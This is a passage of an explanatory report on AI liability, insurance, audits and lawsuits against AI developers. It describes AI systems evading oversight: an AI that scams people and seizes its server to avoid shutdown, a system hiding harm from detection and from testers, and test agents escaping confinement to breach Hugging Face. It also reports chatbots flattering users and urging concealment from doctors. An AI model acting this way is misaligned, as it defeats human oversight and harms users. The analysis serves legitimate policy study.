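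The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an excessive award can violate due process, and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the award compares with the harm or potential harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and it restricted awards based on harm to people outside the lawsuit. If the patients in the clinical trial suffered $50 million of harm and the developer owed $1.95 billion in punitive damages for the uninsurable risk, the punitive award would be 39 times the compensation, and nearly all of it would be for danger to people outside the trial.

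Weil replies that although judges will not remove the malice requirement, a state legislature could, either for AI cases or for all cases. The statute would also warn developers in advance, which matters because the Supreme Court is concerned in part that companies should know what penalties they face. He thinks the Constitution might then be no obstacle. But a warning does not address the Court's other concerns, and no state statute can override the Constitution. Trout proposes a mandatory government fee, which would avoid these limits by charging developers for the risk without a lawsuit.

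### Whether a jury could estimate the risk

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI disaster is. Trout expects juries' estimates to vary greatly from case to case and to leave out much of the available information. A developer might then decide that its money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety.

Weil points out that juries already put a figure on pain and suffering, which nobody can measure. In his cases, each side would call experts, and the jury would decide whom to believe. The jury would have to estimate only the risk that this company should have seen in this system when it released it, not the chance that AI in general destroys humanity. He suggests that independent testers could list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. Multiplying the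 two chances by the harm for each one, then adding up the results, would give a minimum for N. The jury would have to avoid hindsight, because the accident makes the system look more dangerous than it may have seemed beforehand.

He also argues that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they are unbiased. A developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the average award it expects, so errors in both directions cancel out.

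The argument that jury errors average out is persuasive for a company that can pay any award but not for one that is judgment-proof. Suppose the correct charge is $3 billion, and a third of juries would award $9 billion while the rest would award nothing. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $5 billion would expect to pay about $1.7 billion, because it cannot pay the full $9 billion that would make up for the awards of nothing.

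The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a rule meant to leave juries less discretion. It lists ways in which an AI could kill everyone, and punitive damages rise by a set formula with each item that applies to the accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that it would limit discretion much, because many of the items have no clear yes-or-no answer. A system might, for example, be only partly able to improve itself. He would still welcome a formula simpler than his own if it tracked the risk well, and a legislature could write such a formula into law.

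### Preventing only the small accidents

If developers pay for possible disasters only after small accidents, they can save money by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. The $5 billion developer shows how strong this incentive could be. When a smaller accident is certain, its best choice is the comprehensive programme, at a total cost of about $400 million. If it could buy a filter that prevented 99% of the small accidents but did nothing about the disaster, it could return to the basic programme, with expected costs of about $80 million plus the price of the filter. The filter would be worth up to $320 million to the developer, even though returning to the basic programme would make the world more dangerous.

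Weil told Filan that he worries about this too. His formula reduces the problem through EP, which measures how far the same precautions would have reduced the larger danger. If a cheap filter is the natural way to prevent a certain kind of accident, EP for that kind is low, and more of the charge falls on accidents that developers can prevent only by making the system safer. This approach would fail if developers could cheaply filter out every kind of small accident.

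A second protection comes from CT, the compensable harm expected from the system. If the filter makes an accident a hundred times less likely, CT is a hundred times smaller, and the punitive award after an accident is a hundred times larger. A developer that could pay the award would therefore gain nothing from the filter. In this example, though, the award would be $195 billion, and the developer has only $5 billion. Weil also suggests that juries could in practice measure the compensable harm the system had actually done. This is much easier, but it would remove the protection, because the award would no longer grow as accidents became rarer.

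### Disasters that come without warning

Weil's method fails if no smaller accident comes before the disaster. Filan gives the example of an AI capable enough to both cause serious harm and escape detection. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first.

He told Filan that the system would not need many small accidents as warnings, or even any. If a statute already set out the rule, developers would act on the expectation that a small accident would probably come before a catastrophe. Filan replied that ten cases would still be much better than one, because they would show developers how juries decide and average out the differences between juries.

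Weil gives two reasons to expect warnings. An AI might have a narrow or short-term goal, such as finishing the clinical trial, and not care whether anyone finds out afterwards what it did. Or it might try something more ambitious and fail. For example, it might scam people to build up money and take over the server it runs on before its operators manage to shut it down. Even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different version might, so its developer would still have to worry about a charge.

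These examples are plausible, but they are least convincing for the most capable systems, which would have the best chance of hiding what they were doing until they could succeed. In Ramakrishnan's example, the prospect of Weil's charge no longer makes the developer choose the comprehensive programme once the chance of a smaller accident falls below about 17%. Below about 1.5%, the developer goes back to the basic one. Weil says he does not know how the probabilities of small and large harms are related. He accepts that governments would need other tools if developers could be confident that a disaster would come without warning.

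### A company with nothing left to lose

Liability can also make a company more reckless once it has done serious harm. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a disaster it cannot pay for and is awaiting judgment. The developer may rationally take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion expects to owe $8 billion to the victims of a disaster. It could rush out a new model that has a 30% chance of earning $10 billion and a 70% chance of losing the $5 billion. On average the gamble loses $500 million, so a healthy company would turn it down. But this developer will go bankrupt when the judgment comes unless it takes the gamble, which gives it a 30% chance of paying its victims in full and keeping $7 billion. In the other 70% of cases, the victims lose the $5 billion they could have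 collected, and anyone the new model hurts can't collect anything either.

AI developers might gamble by racing even faster towards systems far more capable than people, which Ramakrishnan calls "socially catastrophic". The prospect of a government bailout would not remove the danger, because the executives making the decision could still lose their money, status and power if the company failed.

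Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability may reduce the pressure on a developer to gamble, because the developer has some chance of winning and a reckless release before the trial could turn the jury against it. Under strict liability, its conduct matters less to the verdict. But he accepts that any serious exposure to liability creates some pressure to gamble, and he suggests that legislatures could make directors and officers personally liable in some cases.

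The punitive damages Weil proposes could leave a developer owing more than it owns before it causes a catastrophe. In the clinical trial case, a company might face a ruinous award after an accident that injured a few hundred people. It would still have its staff, its computers and perhaps a half-finished model that could earn enough to save it.

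## Can insurers and private auditors police AI developers?

An insurer that has promised to pay a developer's victims stands to lose a lot if the developer takes risks, even when the developer is close to ruin and has little to lose itself. Some scholars therefore hope that insurers could do part of a regulator's job. Others would give that job to private auditors, and would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they accept an audit.

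Insurance probably will not work without liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). A company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to buy a policy.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can charge riskier customers more, refuse to cover a company until it adopts certain safeguards, and inspect it afterwards. It can also exclude particular dangers from the policy, or refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. Fewer accidents mean fewer claims, so insurers sometimes fund safety research too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical equipment, then a new cause of fires. No law required manufacturers to get the laboratory's mark,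 but it became an informal test of whether a product was insurable. Electrical codes later adopted some of the laboratory's standards.

Insurance also weakens the customer's reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Take the developer that can spend $2 million to cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.2%. If a policy covers the whole harm at a fixed price, the precaution saves the developer nothing. If the insurer can check for the precaution and charge a fair premium, the developer takes it because the premium falls from $5 million to $1 million. An insurer that can't check could make the developer pay the first part of any loss. But that part would have to be at least $250 million to make the precaution worthwhile, which leaves the developer with half the risk it wanted to insure.

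Lawyers and economists disagree about how often insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm where companies were already taking too little care, especially where an accident would be catastrophic. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, but he did the research before joining.

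In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer owns $5 billion and might cause a $200 billion disaster. Under strict liability and without insurance, it chooses the basic safety programme. The law could make it buy $10 billion of cover, which Weil thinks is about the most insurers tend to sell. The disaster would still bankrupt it, so the policy could not make it any more careless about that disaster. If the premium depended on the safety programme, moving from the basic to the advanced one would cost $40 million but save $50 million in premiums and $25 million in the developer's own expected losses. The developer would switch, which would halve the risk. It would choose the comprehensive programme, the best one for society, only if it had to buy more than $32.5 billion of cover.

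Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with a minimum that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer would need far more cover for a model that could help someone make a pathogen than for one that could only draft letters. If no insurer would sell that much, the developer could not lawfully go ahead, so insurers would have a kind of veto. The proposal depends on someone measuring the capabilities. If developers ran their own tests, they would pay more for insurance with every danger they found.

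### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Frontier developers struggle to buy even ordinary amounts of cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot get enough because insurers balk at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits the two companies face. Very large companies such as Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through subsidiaries, but a subsidiary has little power to police its parent.

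Businesses that use AI have had unplanned insurance cover, because their general policies did not mention AI and so could be read as covering its mistakes. Insurers had not charged for this risk. In January 2026 new standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and others filed exclusions of their own. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

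Specialist insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI risk. The public material addressed 461 of the possible combinations, claiming cover in 53% of them, excluding the risk in 20% and leaving the matter unclear in the rest. These figures describe what insurers advertise, and the share of combinations in which they would pay a claim is probably smaller than 53%.

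Insurers specialise in different AI risks. Munich Re has backed guarantees since 2018 that a model's accuracy will not decay, Coalition pays for the response to a deepfake, and several others cover hallucinations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million of liability cover for AI agents, linked to an audit. That is the highest limit on the market, and it is 1/650 of the cover that would persuade Ramakrishnan's developer to adopt the comprehensive programme.

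None of the 26 products covers a failure in one developer's model that causes losses for many insured businesses at once. Insurers normally rely on their customers' accidents being independent, so that everyone's premiums cover the losses of a few customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through a developer's servers, so a fault in one model could lead to thousands of claims in the same week. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. Insurers can therefore put pressure on a business that deploys a model carelessly, but they currently have much less influence over the company that trained it.

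### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance will make AI much safer, because insurers have covered cyberattacks for more than two decades without doing much to prevent them. Companies seldom had to report attacks, so insurers did not know how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data a poor guide. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

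Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards, and most based their premiums on revenue or industry instead, so a company that improved its security saved little. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection could lose the customer to a rival that didn't. Insurers' claims records were poor evidence of which safeguards worked, because the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes kept that information out in case of a lawsuit.

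Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may manage the risk of self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and fairly frequent. They think chatbots and agents will be harder to insure than cyberattacks were, because the harms range from a wrong price to a misdirected bank transfer and experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They expect insurers to respond to heavier liability by hiring lawyers and requiring symbolic safeguards, which would reduce what developers owe without reducing the harm.

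Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. With help from cloud providers, they now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring certain safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also gives insurers some of the credit for the spread of multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Such tests are most useful for finding ordinary errors and would be less reliable on a model that was deliberately hiding something from its testers.

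His other argument is that crude premiums still do some good. If an insurer charges by the amount of use, a developer pays more as it deploys more, which would slow a race. But a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one for the same amount of use, so in Shavell's terms the premium reduces the level of activity without raising the level of care.

Both sides agree about the lawyers. Trout, like Schwarcz and Wolff, wants developers to disclose more. He would also remove the need to prove fault for catastrophes, so that insurers would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. His example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. This fits his theory, but machinery and working conditions also changed over those two decades.

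### Insuring nuclear power

Trout's best evidence comes from an industry that began with very little accident data. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, because many people thought that no company would build reactors if a single accident could expose it to unlimited claims. Under the current rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out, the money for victims comes from two sources:

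- **Private insurance.** Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers sell.
- **The rest of the industry.** If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.

Together these come to about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. The owners cannot avoid liability by blaming a supplier, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. They owe nothing beyond that amount, and Congress decides whether to pay victims more.

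No accident has yet used the shared money. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for damage above it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

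Insurers also monitored the reactors. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the liability cover, so it can inspect a plant and insist on changes without losing the customer to a rival. A separate insurer, owned jointly by the utilities, requires its members to join the industry's inspection body. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how one company ignored that body's warnings until the body took them to the company's board, which led to the removal of two senior executives. In the 1970s the insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years.

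Trout would apply the model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap this liability and require insurance for it. He would set the cap well above what developers own, so that they have more at stake than they do now. He expects that raising the cap beyond roughly $200 billion would discourage development without making it any safer.

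The reactor owners' shared fund would be hard for AI developers to copy. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five developers would have to raise $3 billion each, possibly just after a disaster had scared off their investors. Equal shares also give each owner a stronger reason to monitor the others than to improve its own plant, because the owner at fault pays no more into the fund than anyone else. An inspector's report on an AI model may be out of date within months, whereas reactors change slowly.

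Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. No single member would control it, and it could fund safety research that no single developer would pay for. It might also ease the antitrust problem, since the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much antitrust law. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor.

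### The state as insurer of last resort

Neither a mutual nor a pool could pay for harms as large as Weil's uninsurable risks. Trout proposes that the government cover them and charge developers for it. Any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely the disasters were in a regular survey.

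Developers would want to understate the danger, so the survey would pay people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to put the chance of some disaster at one in 1,000, and 20% do, that answer earns a reward. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate how many share it. If most others answer honestly, each person does best by answering honestly too. Trout would also consider leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

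The fees would pay for safety research under a formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the formula would raise its budget to $16 million, but if one developer gave $4 million alone, the state would add nothing.

Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would not depend on a smaller accident happening first. But a fee equal to the full expected harm could be just as unaffordable. The survey also rewards agreement among experts, who may all be wrong in the same way about a danger nobody has seen.

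*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also raises a political objection. It warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and so encourage them to take more risk. Trout replies that the state already bears the risk, because no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so it may as well charge for that protection. This argument holds only if the fee rises with the danger. Reactor owners paid the government a fee based on a plant's power output, which, as Trout notes, gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance, introduced after the September 2001 attacks, is a plain subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

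### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, proposed a different use of private companies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. AI companies would prefer the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator gets poor results and withdrawing its licence. The government could do this where errors are frequent, but poor results would come too late to prevent a catastrophe that may happen only once.

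California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposes a similar but voluntary scheme. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the state's attorney general would charter private bodies to audit and certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against California lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Lawyers call this a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some lawsuits if it follows stated safety practices.

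Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, fears that certifiers would compete by being lenient, because they need developers as customers. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's charter, but may lack the expertise to know when its methods are obsolete. The least careful developers could also stay out of the scheme.

He also thinks an audit could become outdated before its term ends. Suppose criminals find a new way to misuse a certified model, and the developer could prevent $4 million of expected harm by spending $2 million. Under negligence, it would have good reason to spend the money. If its certificate still protected it in court, it would save $2 million by waiting for the next audit. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. A safe harbour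 gives developers the weakest incentives when its standards are most outdated, which is also when the public most needs them to act on their own.

The RISE Act (*S. 2081*), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect developers in a narrower setting. If a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used a model to serve a client, the developer would be immune from suits over the model's errors unless it had been reckless or worse. In return, the developer would have to publish documents on the model's training data, testing, known limits and intended behaviour, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault.

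The theory behind the bill is sound, within limits. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making the user liable works best if users can see how reliable the system is. But the bill requires developers to describe faults, not fix them, and a long list of known limits doesn't tell a doctor how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular patient.

Haykel suggests limiting the protection further. The law could, for instance, protect certified developers only from lawsuits by their own customers, who chose to use the product, and leave strangers free to sue. It could also cap damages, though a cap set too low would weaken the incentive to be careful, as a lack of assets does.

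### Audits by statute and by promise

Illinois has required audits without offering immunity in return. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets an earlier deadline. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

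| Scheme | Who takes part | What the company does | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, by law | Undergoes an independent audit every year from 2028 | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by agreement | Hires an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Nothing in law |
| SB 813 (bill) | Developers that choose to | Passes a private certifier's audit | A defence to some California lawsuits |
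| RISE Act (bill) | Developers that choose to | Publishes and updates documents about the model | Immunity when licensed professionals use the model |

The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. An auditor hired in December will therefore start work without knowing the standards it may have to apply. The Illinois timetable allows more time to settle such questions, but developers will release many models before the first compulsory audit.

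### When the audited company pays

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, so an auditor that reports too many problems risks losing the client. The best-known failure in financial auditing involved Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other work, and had approved accounts that concealed large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of choosing the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but the audited company still pays the auditor.

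Research on whether clients' payments affect auditors' judgement has produced mixed results. In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work. In the same year DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that such payments did not make auditors less likely to warn that a client might fail. Neither study could show what happens when the client does not pay for the audit itself, because every company studied paid for its own audit.

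Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

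AI auditors may be under more pressure to please their clients than accountants are. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that offends one may lose much of its market, and it has no long-established rules to cite when a client objects. Illinois or the White House could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all the developers contribute to.

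An insurer could also hire the auditor. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers want accurate audits because they pay when an audit misses something. This would work best with a mutual or a single pool, as in nuclear power. Insurers competing for a few very large customers have the same reason as cyber insurers to keep their inspections light.

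## How are courts applying existing law to AI developers?

American judges are deciding whether AI developers are liable to people who blame chatbots for their injuries. Families, shooting victims and state governments have sued, mostly over suicides and violence. So far judges have ruled mainly on preliminary matters, such as which court should hear a case and whether the law allows the claim. Almost all of the plaintiffs' allegations about the companies are still unproven.

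### The chatbot as a product

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

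Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A reply that encourages a suicidal boy expresses an idea, but it also results from choices the company made when building the system. Lawyers in later cases have therefore concentrated on those choices. The petition behind the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) blames ChatGPT's humanlike manner, its tendency to flatter users and its ability to remember intimate details.

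In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Ramakrishnan cites. No jury decided what caused the boy's death, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing of GPT-4o before its launch.

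OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, its answer to the lawsuit blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Whether the use was unforeseeable matters most, because a manufacturer generally has to guard against misuse it could reasonably expect, and a teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide is easy to expect. The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. Only evidence from inside the company can show whether it did, and whether a week was enough.

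*First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns a victim who was not the chatbot's user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank, as executor of her estate, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the Soelberg estate's allegation that the chatbot told him he was sane, that he had computer chips in his brain and that enemies were trying to assassinate him.

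OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to halt the second case because it overlapped with the first. He refused in April 2026, reasoning that a design might contribute to a user's suicide without contributing to the killing of someone else, or vice versa. Both cases can continue, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

The state cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 the San Francisco court grouped 12 of them, including *Raine* and *First County Bank*, so that one judge could manage the evidence and legal arguments they share. The Raines and the bank opposed the grouping. The court paused all 12 cases until that judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that he was approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, almost a year after the Raines sued. Tech Justice Law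 (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, expects the three suits it announced in October to join the group. One concerns a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental illness.

Another October suit shows how plaintiffs might prove that a safer design was possible. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' claim that ChatGPT wrote the 25-day plan for stopping and urged her to hide it from her doctors. They cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice.

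The comparison is good evidence that a limit was feasible, but it doesn't show whether a limit would have done more good than harm. Under California's usual design test, OpenAI could argue that the benefits of flexible medical answers outweigh the risks. It says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That argument would be much weaker as a defence of advice to deceive a doctor, which is what the parents allege.

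### Warning the police

Some victims complain more about how a developer handled a conversation than about what its chatbot said. In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for violent content in June 2025, and the company had closed it. She opened another account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

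Seven families sued OpenAI in April over a mass shooting at a Canadian school, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports their main allegation, that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took part in the original decision or that public relations played any role. It has also asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia would be a better place for them.

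The law does not usually require people to warn strangers about someone else's plans. California makes an exception for psychotherapists. Its supreme court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) requires them to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The families would benefit if courts recognised a similar duty for developers. Courts can decide this without classifying ChatGPT as a product, because this is an ordinary negligence claim about the judgement of OpenAI's staff, although the relationship involved is unusual.

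The public may soon be able to judge some of the evidence. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a federal judge has ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on 8 December 2026, with some redactions. OpenAI had opposed the release under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts companies from disclosing their users' messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT.

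OpenAI has a stronger position in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, unless the plaintiffs can show that it had a similar warning. They allege that the gunman planned the attack with ChatGPT's help. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In October, OpenAI added that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). It has also invoked the First Amendment. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too.

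A judge who followed Conway would probably reject the argument that ChatGPT can never be a product, but might still rule for OpenAI on claims about the facts the gunman obtained from ChatGPT, because supplying a fact is much closer to expressing an idea than failing to check a user's age is.

### When the conversation is the only evidence

A family that sues for negligence often starts with only a chat log, which shows what the model wrote but not which tests the developer skipped or which warnings its managers ignored. This makes it hard to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which lawyers call a breach of duty. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. The cost of finding the missing evidence may stop some families from suing.

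Plaintiffs also need experts who can explain the evidence to a jury. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Others rely on the developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, a model's plainly unacceptable behaviour would be enough to get the case to a jury. The jury could infer from that behaviour that the developer either missed a serious danger that a reasonable test would have revealed or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The jury could also believe the developer's evidence of care and reject the claim. The stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it took care.

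Many states already allow the same kind of inference in products cases, where a jury can conclude from an obvious malfunction that the product was defective. The older negligence doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* is harder to use. One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that did the harm, which is a poor test for a model used by millions of strangers. Ramakrishnan prefers the version based on whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from carelessness.

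The number of conversations complicates the answer. Suppose a careful developer's model encourages a user's suicide once in a billion conversations, and a careless developer's model does so once in ten million. After ten billion conversations, the careful developer's model would have done it about 10 times and the careless developer's about 1,000 times. A jury can't tell from a single chat log which developer it is dealing with, since both would have produced at least one such log. The jury could tell from the total, which only the developer can count. This is a reason to prefer the stronger version of the rule, which would give the developer an incentive to produce that figure.

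Some scholars object to making these cases easier, because the need to prove carelessness makes victims' lawyers uncover and publicise what companies did. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He adds that lawyers in the first suits have investigated anyway, as the allegations about GPT-4o's launch show. But those lawyers still have to prove carelessness, so their efforts are weak evidence of how much they would investigate if a chat log were enough to reach a jury.

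### State governments as plaintiffs

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the central charge is that OpenAI engaged in false advertising by telling parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

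Consumer protection law avoids several difficulties that the families face. A state generally doesn't have to show that a misleading claim caused a particular death, and it can sue over the advertising of a service as well as a product. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states also object to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. A developer that had said little about safety would be harder to sue over misleading claims.

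The nine courts could reach different conclusions even though the facts before them are nearly identical, as the long passages shared by the October complaints show. Such disagreement would be expensive for OpenAI, but it would show how much the result depends on each state's statute.

### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code and models. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the incident on 30 September. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, so, unlike in the chatbot cases, there is little doubt about who did it, but it is difficult to find a legal claim that fits.

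| Possible claim | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Products liability | OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them |
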